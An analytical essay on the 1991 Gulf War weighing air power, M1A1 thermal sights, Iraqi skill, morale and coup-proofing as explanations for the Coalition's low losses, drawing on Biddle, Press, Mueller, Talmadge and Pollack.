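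The casualty figures fit these accounts. Iraqi tanks had crews of three or four. If the crews of the 1,850 destroyed tanks had been inside, and most had died, their deaths alone would make up well over half of Conetta's 9,000. Many of the tanks were therefore probably empty when the bombs hit. Some crews still left their tanks during the ground war, when they mistook the first shells for another air raid and ran to their shelters.

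### Press's case against air power

The political scientist Daryl Press argues in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001) that writers on the war have given bombing too much credit, and that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for Iraq's defeat. He attributes the defeat to the far better training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait when the United States had Cold War forces to spare. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a critical blog post, lists five ways bombing might have crippled the Iraqi army: stopping its movement, cutting its command links, starving it of supplies, breaking its morale or destroying its equipment. Press argues that bombing did none of these to a decisive degree.

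#### Movement

The best evidence against Press's claim about movement comes from Khafji, Iraq's only organised offensive of the war. On the night of 29 January, a Joint STARS aircraft, whose radar detects moving vehicles, spotted parts of two Iraqi divisions heading for the Saudi border. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Epic Little Battle of Khafji* calls the battle a turning point in the debate over whether air power can defeat moving armies. An Air Force study found that aircraft stopped armoured columns at night and at short notice, without a coordinated ground counterattack. The magazine is sympathetic to the Air Force, and Saudi and Qatari troops had to retake the town, but the Iraqis attempted no other large attack before the ground war.

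Iraqi units could still move when they had to. The Tawakalna, a Republican Guard division, left its positions on 24 February and was in VII Corps' path two days later. The rest of the blocking force also moved into place in the last few days, and much of the Guard later escaped northwards. The blog post responds that commanders missed a chance to bomb the Guard on the move, and that aircraft could have done more with better information. That may be true of future wars, but Press is right that bombing did not pin the Guard down in this one.

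#### Command

Iraqi commanders learned enough about the left hook to choose a line on which to block it, and they got orders through to several divisions. This supports Press. But the same commanders had earlier missed the Coalition's shift westwards. They missed it because the Coalition controlled the air, and the Coalition could have used that control to hide the shift without bombing the Iraqi army for five weeks.

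The Washington Institute, a research centre on Middle East policy, pointed out during the war that damage to Iraq's command links would have little effect until a ground attack forced Iraqi units to react quickly. The effects of the air and ground campaigns are therefore hard to separate, since the ground attack made the earlier bombing more useful.

#### Supply

An army in trenches uses little fuel or ammunition, so attacks on roads, bridges and depots weaken it slowly. The Washington Institute expected the Iraqis to run short soon after ground fighting began, when they would use supplies much faster. The ground war ended too quickly to test this prediction for the Republican Guard, which had enough fuel to move on 24 February and enough ammunition to fight on the 26th. Many prisoners from the border divisions were hungry and thirsty, although Iraq had supplied those units badly from the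 start.

#### Morale

Press argues that the Guard and the regular army's better divisions showed no sign of broken morale. The blog post objects that their apparent courage may have been the desperation of confused men. Biddle's evidence from 73 Easting counts against this. One Iraqi battalion was close enough to hear the battle and had hours to leave or surrender after the Americans halted, but it stayed and fought. The Tawakalna also counterattacked after losing its positions. Conscripts at the border had already shown that soldiers could surrender safely.

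The border troops' morale did collapse, and this is where Press's argument is weakest. They endured some of the worst bombing and the worst shortages, but they were also the least motivated soldiers in the theatre. The Guard was better motivated and less heavily bombed, so the record can't show how a motivated division would have behaved after losing most of its tanks, or how the border conscripts would have behaved without the bombing.

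#### Attrition

Press and the blog post both give Iraq's losses of armoured vehicles as about 40 per cent. Biddle's separate figures for tanks and troop carriers give the same overall figure. Press thinks the loss was not decisive, because the Iraqis still had enough vehicles for a favourable ratio of defenders to attackers. The blog post disagrees, arguing that an army already inferior to its enemy cannot easily spare 40 per cent of its vehicles.

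A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this loss could have mattered. Suppose that each side destroys enemy vehicles at a rate proportional to the number of its own vehicles in action, an assumption known as Lanchester's square law. Let A be the number of attacking vehicles, B the number of defending ones, and α and β the rates at which each attacker and each defender destroys enemies. If the attacker destroys the whole defending force while losing only a small part of its own, its losses L are approximately:

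L ≈ (β / α) × B² / 2A

The attacker's losses depend on the square of the defender's numbers. If bombing destroys 48 per cent of the defenders, the attacker loses about a quarter as many vehicles as it would have without the bombing. If it destroys 24 per cent, as it did in the Republican Guard, the attacker still loses more than half as many. Real battles are more complicated, but the calculation suggests that the destruction of Iraqi equipment explains only part of why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. The destruction explains least about the battles with the Guard, which fought harder than the other Iraqi forces.

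### Whether bombing was sufficient or necessary

After 38 days, bombing had not driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which supports Press's claim that it was not enough. But two days before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal within three weeks, and Bush rejected it as too conditional. Perhaps a longer bombing campaign would have forced Iraq out, or perhaps Saddam Hussein was only playing for time. The blog post also points out that Baghdad announced a withdrawal on the second day of the ground war, before the main battles of the left hook. But by then Coalition troops had broken through the border defences.

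It is harder to tell whether bombing was necessary. Press's best evidence that it was not is that the outcome hardly varied with the damage. The Guard lost less than a quarter of its tanks to aircraft and was still beaten as badly as units that had lost far more. But every Iraqi division had spent weeks under air attack, so there is no unbombed division for comparison. Crews could also learn to avoid their tanks after seeing only a few explode, an effect that the number of wrecks does not measure.

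Whether the bombing was necessary also depends on whether it is meant to explain the Coalition's victory or its low losses. Biddle (1997), *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, criticises an earlier article by Press for explaining why the victory was one-sided but not why the Coalition lost so few soldiers. The same objection applies to the bombing. The Coalition would very probably have beaten the Iraqi army without five weeks of bombing, but Press's evidence does not show that it would have lost only 240 people.

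### Keaney's defence of the air campaign

In *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict* (1997), Thomas Keaney, who had worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, defended the bombing against Biddle's original article. He argued that air attack had left Iraqi soldiers throughout the theatre unwilling or unable to respond when the ground war began. He saw the Iraqis who fought as isolated pockets of resistance, and 73 Easting as one of the few places where they had massed on a front of any size.

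Biddle replied that this battle involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the blocking force and covered only 15 kilometres of a front more than 80 kilometres long. VII Corps fought the rest of the force with very similar results. Biddle's argument is stronger on this point. Keaney's description fits the border well, but not the units VII Corps met.

Keaney also blamed the bombing for the Iraqis' failure to coordinate their forces, while Biddle attributes that failure to lack of skill. Poor training explains many of the Iraqi mistakes better than bombing does, since crews under air attack had more reason to dig their tanks in properly. Biddle also attributes the near absence of effective Iraqi artillery fire at 73 Easting to lack of skill, but aircraft had destroyed more than half of the guns in the theatre. The bombing was probably part of the reason, even if the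 Guard had lost fewer guns than other units, as it had lost fewer tanks.

Finally, Keaney objected that Biddle had looked for a revolution in warfare by studying tanks against tanks, when revolutions usually come from pitting one kind of weapon against another. Biddle answered that this has always happened in battle, for example when artillery fires on infantry. That is true, but an Iraqi tank crew in 1991 was unusually helpless against an aircraft that it could neither see nor hit. Biddle himself thinks that fear of air attack left many tanks empty when the ground troops arrived. He and Keaney disagree mainly over whether bombing would have done as much to a more competent army.

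## Tanks, thermal sights and armour

The Republican Guard tanks that survived the bombing did very little damage to VII Corps, although their crews fought back. Many accounts attribute this to the M1A1 Abrams, the US Army's main tank, which had better sights, ammunition and armour than any Iraqi tank. But the Marines and the crews of lighter vehicles went into close combat without most of these advantages and also had few losses.

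### How far apart the tanks were

Iraq's best tank was the Soviet T-72, bought in export versions mainly for the Republican Guard. Most other Iraqi units had the older T-55 and T-62 or Chinese copies. The US Army's armoured divisions had M1A1s, but the Marines still relied mainly on the M60A1. The table gives the year each tank entered service.

| | M1A1 (US Army) | M60A1 (US Marines) | T-72 (Republican Guard) | T-55 (regular Iraqi army) |
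|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1985 | 1962 | 1973; latest export version about 1982 | 1958 |
| Main gun | 120 mm | 105 mm | 125 mm | 100 mm |
| Sight for night and dust | Thermal | Light amplifier | Infrared, with a searchlight; about 1,000 metres at most | Infrared, with a searchlight |
| Range-finding | Laser and computer | Optical | Laser on the latest version, optical on others | Mostly by eye |
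| Firing range in 1991 | Usually beyond 2,000 metres | 1,200 metres on average | Guns preset for 1,800 metres | No reliable figure |
| Armour | Composite, with depleted uranium in the newest tanks | Steel | Steel, with composite at the front | Steel |

The age difference between opposing tanks is a poor guide to the fighting. The M1A1 was 27 years newer than the T-55, but only 12 years newer than the original T-72 and about three years newer than the latest export T-72. The Marines' M60A1 was 11 years older than the original T-72.

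The thermal sight was the most important difference. The US Army's M60A3, first fielded in February 1979 (GAO, *Abrams Tank Operating Costs*, 1991), soon had one too, while even the Soviet army had hardly any in its tanks in 1991. The gap was much more in what crews had in their tanks than in what engineers knew how to build. Scales (1993) writes in *Certain Victory*, the US Army's own account of the war, that most of the technology behind the Abrams's superiority was already 30 years old, and that Iraq had bought many of the same basic advances on the arms market.

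Marine analysts who interviewed gunners after the war reached a similar view. Their July 1991 assessment, quoted by the defence news site Defense Media Network, called the M1A1 the best tank on the battlefield and attributed its dominance to the thermal sight and laser rangefinder. The M1A1's bigger gun mattered less, since the analysts found that the M60A1's 105 mm gun could also destroy every type of Iraqi tank from any angle.

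### Satellite navigation

The left hook took thousands of vehicles across desert with few roads or landmarks, partly at night and through a sandstorm. Many crews navigated with the Global Positioning System, whose receivers calculate their position from satellite signals. The satellite network was still incomplete, and the Army had so few military receivers that it bought thousands of civilian ones.

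Scales describes how one crew used a receiver. The loader, whose main job was to put shells into the gun, read the display mounted above the gun every few seconds and corrected the driver's heading. The 3rd Armored Division's artillery used satellite receivers, or the navigation units built into its rocket launchers, to stop, work out its position and open fire in under eight minutes.

Satellite navigation probably saved lives mainly by helping tanks arrive together. A unit that lost its way in the sandstorm might have met the Iraqis a few tanks at a time, and a few tanks with good sights can't destroy a whole defensive line before it fires back. The civilian receivers were on public sale before the war, so the Coalition owed this advantage more to preparation than to secret technology.

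### From seeing first to killing without loss

Thermal sights detect infrared radiation with a wavelength about twenty times that of visible light, so fine dust and smoke scatter it much less. On the afternoon of 26 February, a sandstorm cut visibility to the naked eye to about 900 metres, but American cavalry opened fire on the Republican Guard at 2,400 metres. Biddle puts the M1A1's range advantage in the storm at more than 1,600 metres.

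After finding a target, the gunner has to know its range, because a shell falls as it flies. An M1A1 gunner fired a laser at the target, and a computer used the time the reflection took to return to set the gun's elevation. Iraqi crews had set their guns for 1,800 metres, the standard Soviet setting, and nearly all their shots at the cavalry fell short. At a muzzle velocity of about 1,800 metres per second, and ignoring air resistance, a shell from a gun set for 1,800 metres is about 2.2 metres too low at 2,400 metres. An M1A1 is about 2.4 metres high, so a shell aimed at the middle of one at that distance hits the sand more than 200 metres in front of it.

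The M1A1's gun was also stabilised, which kept it on target while the tank moved. Iraqi gunners could see only muzzle flashes and assumed the tanks were stationary, so their better shots passed through places the Americans had left seconds earlier.

The number of hits, N, that an attacking tank can make before the defenders see it depends on four quantities:

N = (D / v) × f × p

Here D is the sighting advantage, v the speed at which the attacker closes it, f the number of shots per second and p the share that hit. Suppose the attacker has an advantage of 1,600 metres, advances at 20 kilometres an hour (5.6 metres per second) and fires every ten seconds. Closing the distance takes about 290 seconds, long enough for about 29 shots. If 85 per cent hit, the attacker makes about 24 hits before any defender can see it.

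The speed and the rate of fire are illustrative. The hit rate comes from 73 Easting, where, according to Biddle, American crews hit with 182 of 215 shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. If the tank moves twice as fast and fires half as often, it still makes six hits. At Wadi al-Batin, the largest of the battles described below, there were fewer than four Iraqi armoured vehicles for each attacking tank. In the square-law model used earlier for the bombing, a range advantage means that the defenders destroy no attackers until the attackers come into view, and by then few defenders may be left.

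#### What reduced the advantage

Even flat desert has low rises, which block thermal sights. Captain H. R. McMaster's tank was among the first to meet the Guard at 73 Easting. His gunner found the Iraqis as the tank came over a slight rise, and the laser measured the range at only 1,420 metres. Visibility was 900 metres, so the thermal sight gave an advantage of 520 metres, enough for about eight hits under the assumptions above.

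Dust and fog could also stop the laser rangefinder from working. Scales describes a crew in the 3rd Armored Division that saw a T-72 turning its gun towards them while the rangefinder showed only zeros. The commander raised the range setting by hand from 1,200 metres. The first shot fell short, and the second, fired three seconds later, destroyed the T-72. A quicker Iraqi crew could have won the exchange.

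Thermal sights made friendly fire more likely because gunners could hit vehicles that they could not identify. In one confused fight on the night of 26 February, American fire killed two soldiers of a cavalry squadron and knocked out three of its Bradleys, lightly armoured vehicles that carry infantry or scouts. In the whole war, American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. According to Scales, most friendly-fire incidents happened because gunners and pilots mistook American equipment for Iraqi.

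The calculation also depends on the attacker seeing its targets throughout the approach. Most of the Guard's tanks were on the surface behind piles of sand, which made them easy to find. Thermal sights would have detected little of a tank dug in below ground level, and the range advantage would have shrunk.

### The Marines and the lighter vehicles

If the M1A1's technology explains the Coalition's low losses, troops without it should have had heavier losses. Biddle tests this by comparing the Army with the Marines. Two Marine divisions attacked straight through the Iraqi border defences and then fought Iraqi armoured and mechanised divisions, some of which resisted. Most of the Marines' tanks were M60A1s without thermal sights or composite armour. A battalion of M1A1s and an attached Army brigade helped them, but the M60A1 units did most of the fighting. The Marines still lost fewer tanks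 than the Army, in number and as a share of their tanks.

The comparison is good evidence that the M1A1 was not necessary everywhere, but it does not show that thermal sights were unimportant against the Republican Guard, which the Marines did not have to fight. The Marine Corps also estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty, and a crew needs no range advantage against an empty tank. Biddle accepts the estimate and attributes the empty vehicles to the Iraqi crews' lack of warning as well as their fear of air attack.

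The M1A1's heavy armour can't be the main reason for the Coalition's low losses, because Iraqi gunners also destroyed very few lighter vehicles. VII Corps sent about as many Bradleys as M1A1s into close combat, and the British army used hundreds of Warriors, a similar type. A tank shell could go straight through either vehicle. By Biddle's count, the whole Coalition lost about 15 tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles in combat. But Bradley crews shared some of the M1A1's other advantages, since they had thermal sights and depleted-uranium ammunition that could destroy a T-55.

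The Marines' light armoured vehicles had neither thermal sights nor thick armour, and their 25 mm shells could not penetrate Iraqi tanks. Some still helped to repel an Iraqi counterattack at the Burqan oil field in Kuwait without loss. In *Lessons from Ground Combat in the Gulf* (1997), Press used Burqan to argue that skilled American troops would have won easily with older weapons. Biddle replied that the Marines were defending there, and that defenders have often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses. In 1973, for example, Israel stopped an Iraqi armoured division without losses. Press pointed out that the Marines had also counterattacked, but those counterattacks hit Iraqis who were moving or assembling in the open. Burqan is therefore weak evidence about assaults on prepared positions, which made up most of the Coalition's ground fighting.

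#### Mock battles in California

Biddle's other test comes from the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert. In hundreds of mock battles there, a resident American force imitating troops equipped with T-72s had almost always beaten Army units with M1A1s, Bradleys and thermal sights.

The exercises show that better tanks don't guarantee victory, but they exaggerate how much skill can make up for worse tanks. The resident force fights on the same ground all year, while its opponents are there to learn. The crews also fire lasers instead of shells, and dust and smoke can block a laser even when the crew can see the target through a thermal sight. The exercises therefore remove part of the advantage that the M1A1 had in the sandstorm of 26 February.

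### Wadi al-Batin

On the evening of 26 February, an American battalion with 41 M1A1s attacked a brigade of the Tawakalna Division near the Wadi al-Batin, a dry valley along Kuwait's western edge. According to Scales, the Iraqis had more than 150 armoured vehicles. The American tanks went ahead of the Bradleys, which fired in support from about three kilometres back. As they advanced, the tank crews destroyed several dozen Iraqi vehicles at long range.

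The Iraqi commander had placed part of his force behind a ridge, where the Americans could not see it until they reached the top. T-72s and infantry vehicles stood within about 1,000 metres, behind thick earth walls and a minefield. So many Iraqi vehicles were already burning that their heat blinded some of the thermal sights. The Americans lost four tanks, but none of their soldiers died. They later counted 76 destroyed T-72s and 84 destroyed infantry fighting vehicles.

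Press argued that this battle shows the M1A1 could have beaten a skilled defender. The Iraqis had denied the Americans their range advantage, as a skilled army would, and still lost. He thought the tank's armour explained the result, because T-72 shells could not penetrate it even at very close range.

Biddle replied that the Iraqis had done only one thing well. Their tanks were stationary and firing at exposed targets at very short range, but at least 76 T-72s made only between four and 11 hits. The minimum is the four hits on the sides or rear of American tanks that Scales describes. The maximum adds the seven times that T-72s hit the front of an M1 in the whole war, any of which may have happened in this battle. All four side or rear hits penetrated, and at least one of the four tanks the Americans lost burned out completely.

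Other accounts are more flattering to the M1A1. The Army told Congress in March 1991 that seven crews had reported being hit by T-72 shells without damage, according to Defense Media Network. This matches Biddle's count of seven frontal hits but leaves out the hits on the sides and rear, and the Army was defending its budget at the time. The Army's operations staff also reported that the enemy had destroyed no Abrams tanks, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Early Performance Assessment of Bradley and Abrams* (1992). That is hard to reconcile with Scales's account of a tank burning after its ammunition exploded, unless the staff counted such losses under another heading.

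Biddle has the stronger argument. All tanks have thinner armour on their sides and rear, and a competent defender aims there. In a study of American Sherman tanks in the Second World War, 70 per cent of German hits were on the sides or rear. To estimate the effect of better Iraqi gunnery, suppose that only half of the 76 T-72s were still in action when the Americans crossed the ridge, and that each fired one shot with the 85 per cent accuracy of the American crews at 73 Easting. They would have made about 32 hits. If four in 11 of those hits had penetrated, as in Biddle's highest count, the Americans would have lost about a dozen M1A1s to these first shots.

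Press's argument is stronger on crew survival. The M1A1 keeps its ammunition behind a blast door, under roof panels that blow outwards, so an explosion vents away from the crew. In the tank that burned, this and the automatic fire extinguishers gave the crew time to climb out. The T-72 has no such protection, and one penetrating hit often killed everyone aboard. Four tanks were lost without a single death, which is direct evidence that this design helped to keep Coalition deaths low. Biddle objects that crews who escape still have to survive enemy fire on foot. That would matter against a better army, but Iraqi artillery and infantry did little to attack crews who had left their tanks.

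Biddle also suspects that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment, because they would have used it with no more skill. This is plausible for crews who were in their shelters when the attack began, but less so for those who fired back, because better equipment would have prevented some of their mistakes. A laser rangefinder and ballistic computer would have corrected the aim of gunners who had set their sights for 1,800 metres, and a thermal sight would have shown them that the tanks behind the muzzle flashes were moving.

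## Iraqi mistakes and their causes

Many of the Iraqi army's mistakes had little to do with equipment, although better equipment would have helped its gunners. Crews left their tanks above ground, outposts sent no warnings, and the artillery rarely hit anything that moved. Biddle attributes these failures to a lack of skill, meaning the ability to use cover and concealment, give warning, and coordinate different arms under fire. Mueller puts more weight on leadership and will, and thinks that most Iraqi soldiers never intended to fight. The distinction matters because an army that lacks skill can still fight hard.

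### Digging in

A competent tank crew defends from a ramp cut into the ground. At the deep end the whole tank is below the surface, and the commander searches for targets with binoculars from his open hatch. When he sees one, the driver moves up to the shallow end, where only the turret shows. The crew hides the soil it digs out, because a fresh mound would give the position away. According to Biddle, Western units start this work as soon as they occupy a position. If they stay for more than a few hours, they also lay mines and build barriers to slow the attacker.

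The Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface and piled sand around them. On flat desert the mounds were the only landmarks, and American crews could see them from thousands of metres away. The 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, which opened the battle of 73 Easting, fired at every mound as standard practice, whether or not anyone had identified a target behind it. Crews saw their shells go through the sand and the vehicle behind it and continue into the distance.

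The mounds did give some protection against bombing, which Iraq's commanders expected to come first. The military historian Kevin Woods (2008), in *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*, a study of captured Iraqi records, lists preparation for a long air campaign as the first priority in the plan to defend Kuwait. But a tank in a hole is also safer from bomb fragments, and the solid earth around it is too thick for a tank gun to shoot through.

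The Guard's positions also had almost no mines, ditches or wire, although there was a minefield at Wadi al-Batin. Engineers had started preparing the area about two weeks before the battles. The troops who moved in on about 24 February added little to this work and did not rehearse. They had only about two days, but that was enough time to lay some mines. An attacker who has to stop and clear mines within range of the defenders' guns is a much easier target.

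The conscripts on the border had five months and far more obstacles, but they were not much better protected. Mueller quotes the Gulf War Air Power Survey's view that the Iraqi plan there was well conceived but poorly carried out. Wind had uncovered mines and filled trenches with sand. The defenses had gaps between units' sectors, and many of the obstacles had no guns covering them, so attackers could clear them almost undisturbed. Iraqi troops had even marked the safe paths through the minefields with wire. In some places the bigger danger to American troops was their own unexploded munitions.

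### Warning

Since the First World War, Western armies have posted observers or small units in front of their main line. These outposts can delay an attacker or drive off his scouts, but their minimum task is to report that he is coming, which can take a single word over the radio. Commanders can also agree in advance to treat a missed check-in as contact with the enemy, so they are warned even if the observers are killed before they can report.

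At 73 Easting the Iraqis had a few observation posts well forward. The Americans destroyed them, apparently before they sent any message, and the Iraqi commander did not treat their silence as a warning. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the tank next to him blew off. In one troop's sector, the first Iraqi return fire that the Americans saw came about 18 minutes after they made contact with the main line. An attacker moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres in that time, so an outpost that far forward with a working radio could have given the crews as much time as they took to respond.

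The crews' fear of air attack made this mistake deadlier. Prisoners from Medina Ridge, another battle with the Guard, said they had mistaken American artillery fire for an air raid, and many had left their vehicles for shelters. American gunners then killed many of them as they ran back to their vehicles. With a few minutes' warning, the crews could have been in their tanks before the first shot.

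### Artillery, gunnery and maintenance

A defender's artillery should fire on attackers while obstacles hold them up, and lay smoke to hide the defender's own movements. Hitting a moving column is difficult. At 20 kilometres an hour it travels a kilometre in three minutes, so a battery that takes three minutes to correct its aim will miss by a kilometre unless somebody has predicted where the column will be. It is easier to aim at a fixed point in advance and fire when the enemy passes it. According to Biddle, the Guard's gunners could neither hit moving columns nor use this easier method.

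Iraqi batteries also failed to move after firing, which made them easy to find. At 73 Easting, Iraqi artillery tried to provide support only once, and American guns quickly silenced it. The bombing had destroyed many Iraqi guns, but the remaining ones could still have moved.

The Tawakalna Division's counterattack that night had the same weakness. Its commanders sent several waves of vehicles and infantry forward without scouting the American positions and with hardly any covering artillery fire. No engineers laid smoke, and no tanks stayed back to fire in support. The Americans broke up the attack long before it became a serious threat.

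Biddle also lists slow crew drills, poor maintenance and the poor shooting at Wadi al-Batin. Mueller quotes an Iraqi artillery officer who explained that on a busy day his unit might train for an hour, "but not hard."

Biddle considers these low-level failures more important than anything the generals did. He argues that troops who could not hit exposed attackers from prepared positions would have lost under any commander. In a computer simulation of 73 Easting, correcting two of the errors, the sand mounds and the lack of warning, made American losses many times heavier. His argument holds for tank battles in open desert, but better generals might have chosen to fight somewhere else.

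### The attacks at Khafji and Burqan

Iraqi troops made large attacks only twice before the cease-fire. On 29 January they crossed into Saudi Arabia in what Woods calls a raid by several divisions. About 700 men with tanks occupied the empty town of Khafji, where fighting ended on 1 February. By Mueller's account, more than 400 of them surrendered and a body count found about 100 dead, so fewer than 200 can have escaped. On the night of 30 January, aircraft bombed two divisions north of the town for eight hours, and by morning both were in full retreat.

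Iraq's leaders treated the battle of al-Khafji as a success. Woods reports in his chapter "The 'Victory' at al-Khafji" that it became a centrepiece of teaching at the Iraqi War College after 1991. Musings on Iraq's *Review the mother of all battles* (2024), a blog post on the published version of his study, attributes this to the very different way Saddam and his circle saw the war. They seem to have cared more about taking a Saudi town under Coalition bombing than about losing most of the men who took it. An army that teaches its officers to copy such an attack is unlikely to correct the mistakes made in it.

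The other attack came on 25 February, when Iraqi armour moved out of the Burqan oil field against the Marines in Kuwait. The Marines drove it back without loss, which Press took as evidence that skill alone would have been enough. Biddle replied mainly that repelling a clumsy attack is easier than assaulting prepared positions.

Biddle classes the Marines' own counterattack as a meeting engagement, a fight between two moving forces that have not dug in or planned where their guns will fire. Commanders have to improvise in these fights, so skill probably matters more in them than in any other kind of battle. Biddle also points out that aircraft with the most modern weapons protected the Marines when they assaulted prepared positions. Burqan is therefore better evidence of how badly the Iraqis attacked than of what skill could do without modern weapons.

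### Whether the Iraqis fought

Mueller argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that, besides being incompetent, the Iraqi army had largely lost its will to fight, if it ever had any, before the bombing began. Senior officers expected Saddam to withdraw from Kuwait at the last moment. Many soldiers thought Kuwait was worth occupying but not worth a war. According to one report, about 70 per cent of the defenders on the border were Shia Arabs and 20 per cent were Kurds, and both groups rose against Saddam as soon as the war ended.

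Mueller dates most of the desertions to the months before the war. Iraqi soldiers often got a week at home for every three or four at the front, and many never came back. Crossing the lines was harder, because it meant walking through minefields towards enemy guns. A soldier still at the front in January was safest if he stayed away from vehicles, sat out the bombing and surrendered to the first Coalition troops he met.

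The figures for prisoners and casualties support him:

- Coalition troops took about 87,000 prisoners. When the Americans held 37,000 of them, only 800 needed medical attention, a fifth of those for problems such as malnutrition and dehydration. Fewer than one prisoner in fifty, then, was being treated for a battle wound.
- Only 4 per cent of the prisoners in American and British hands were officers. Mueller thinks many officers had left their men early, and they had readier access to vehicles.
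- Mueller counts 146 American battle deaths, two fewer than the official total. At least 35 came from friendly fire, 28 from a Scud missile that hit a barracks and 29 from unexploded munitions. Iraqi defenders therefore killed at most 54 Americans directly.

The Iraqi prisoners are not a fair sample of the army, because most came from units that gave up quickly and soldiers who fought were more likely to die or escape. But the low number of American deaths is hard to explain unless much of the Iraqi army hardly fired.

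The Republican Guard behaved differently. At 73 Easting, American crews reported bullets rattling off their vehicles, so Iraqi soldiers were still shooting when tanks were within a few hundred metres. Some Guard infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired antitank rockets at them from behind. Almost nobody surrendered while his unit's vehicles still worked, but more than 200 men did after the battle, which suggests that the Guard was willing to fight but not fanatical.

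Casualties at Medina Ridge allow a rough comparison between the Iraqi units that fought there and the rest of the army. By Biddle's figures, the American brigade killed 340 Iraqis and took 55 prisoners, or about six dead for every prisoner. In the war as a whole, there were at least three prisoners for every Iraqi soldier killed, even on Conetta's highest estimate of the dead. Mueller suspects that 340 is too high, but it would have to be about 20 times too high to match the ratio for the whole war.

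Mueller accepts that some of the rear units fought "a bit", but says they did so only because the Coalition had trapped them. But the Republican Guard could have surrendered as safely as the conscripts at the border, and mostly did not. His explanation therefore fits events at the border much better than the battles with VII Corps, where the Iraqis were willing to resist but lacked the skill to do much damage.

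Biddle also objects that if the Iraqis were no worse than earlier losers, their poor skill and will cannot explain why the Coalition's losses were so much lower than those of earlier winners. Mueller remarks that no Arab army has ever done well in a conventional war against a reasonably skilled European-style army, and cites the battle of Tel-el-Kebir in 1882, when 10,000 Egyptians surrendered to a British sergeant armed with a stick. In North Africa in the winter of 1940–41, British troops captured about 130,000 Italians, many of whom had little wish to fight, yet Biddle estimates that the British loss rate was still at least ten times the Coalition's in 1991. Poor Iraqi skill and will may have been necessary for the result, but something else must have been different in 1991.

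### Loyalty before skill

Saddam's party had taken power in a coup in 1968, and officers had overthrown earlier Iraqi governments too. Like many rulers in his position, he organised his army partly to stop it from overthrowing him, which political scientists call coup-proofing. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how a ruler who fears his officers promotes them for loyalty, limits large exercises because they could be cover for a coup, keeps decisions at the top, and discourages units from talking to one another.

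These measures help explain the Iraqi errors. Tanks, infantry and artillery cannot support one another if their commanders rarely train or talk together. An outpost is of little use if the officer it reports to waits for orders before responding to its warnings or its silence. Gunners need practice, which uses up ammunition and takes troops out of barracks.

There is direct evidence of such practices in 1991, although much of it is second-hand. Mueller cites writers who describe the Republican Guard as largely a political symbol and an insurance policy for the ruling party, with officers better known for loyalty than skill in many key posts. The Air Power Survey found that commanders often hid desertion, low morale and broken equipment because they feared punishment. Captured officers told congressional investigators that they had lied about how many men they had. Baghdad may therefore have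 known little more than the Americans did about its army's real strength.

The captured records also support this picture. Woods reports that Saddam closely supervised the occupation of Kuwait through three trusted men, including his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid and his half-brother Sabawi Ibrahim. But the records show that Iraqi military intelligence war-gamed the Coalition's options in August 1990 and sketched six possible lines of attack. This is evidence against the view, which Mueller repeats, that Iraq made no serious effort to work out what its enemy would do.

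A map of 15 February 1991, in a secret Iraqi history written in 1994, does not show the Coalition build-up in the west. Either Iraqi headquarters still did not know about the build-up in mid-February, or the historians preferred not to show it. Both explanations suggest that bad news did not easily reach Iraq's leaders.

Nida Alahmad (2015), reviewing a history of the Iran-Iraq war that Woods wrote with Williamson Murray, objects that a history built on records of leaders' meetings tells the story from the president's office. She calls the idea of a totalitarian state run entirely by one man old and simplistic. Her warning also applies to 1991, because records of Saddam's meetings and orders can show what he wanted but are a poor guide to why tank crews did not dig in their tanks.

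### The army that beat Iran

The strongest evidence against calling the Iraqi army hopeless is that it had won a war against Iran three years earlier. It fought badly when it invaded Iran in 1980, and in February 1986 Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, Iraq's main outlet to the Gulf. In early 1987 the Iraqis stopped a huge Iranian offensive near Basra, and in April 1988 they retook al-Faw in less than two days. Iran accepted a cease-fire that summer. Many Western analysts concluded that Iraq had a formidable army.

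Talmadge attributes Iraq's improvement late in the Iran-Iraq War to politics. After 1986, she argues, Saddam feared defeat by Iran more than a coup, so he relaxed his controls on the Republican Guard and some other units. He expanded the Guard, gave able commanders more authority and allowed realistic exercises. These units then fought better, although much of the army did not. When the war ended, Saddam pushed aside some of the generals who had become popular by winning it.

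Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst of the Iraqi military, doubts that the change went so deep. In *Arabs at War* (2002), he describes the offensives of 1988 as scripted operations that staff officers planned in great detail and troops rehearsed repeatedly, sometimes on full-scale models of the objective. That method can work when an army chooses the time and place and its enemy is exhausted, but it is of little use to troops who have two days to prepare for an attack from an unexpected direction. In *Armies of Sand* (2019), Pollack argues that political interference harms Arab armies but doesn't explain why their junior officers so often showed little initiative. He attributes this mainly to habits taught by schools and other institutions.

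The 1991 evidence fits parts of both accounts. The Guard, over which Saddam had loosened his control the most, fought much harder than the conscripts, as Talmadge's argument would predict. But it did not dig in properly or respond when its outposts went silent, which supports Pollack's view that reform had not reached the junior ranks. Pollack's explanation has more difficulty with the change in the army's results between 1986 and 1988, because habits learned in school could hardly have altered much in that time. Scripting may account for the change, but careful scripting is itself a skill, and the generals could use it only once Saddam trusted them.

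Iran was also a different kind of enemy, with few working tanks and aircraft by 1988. It relied heavily on lightly armed infantry, who could not destroy a tank behind a sand mound from two kilometres away. Errors that were fatal against VII Corps had done Iraq much less harm against Iran. Iraqi soldiers' motives were different too. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (1999), a commentary on Iraqi attitudes, points out that Iran was a neighbour that had conquered Iraq several times and might do so again. Few Iraqi soldiers in 1991 would have feared that the Americans wanted to stay.

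## Desert, numbers, time and isolation

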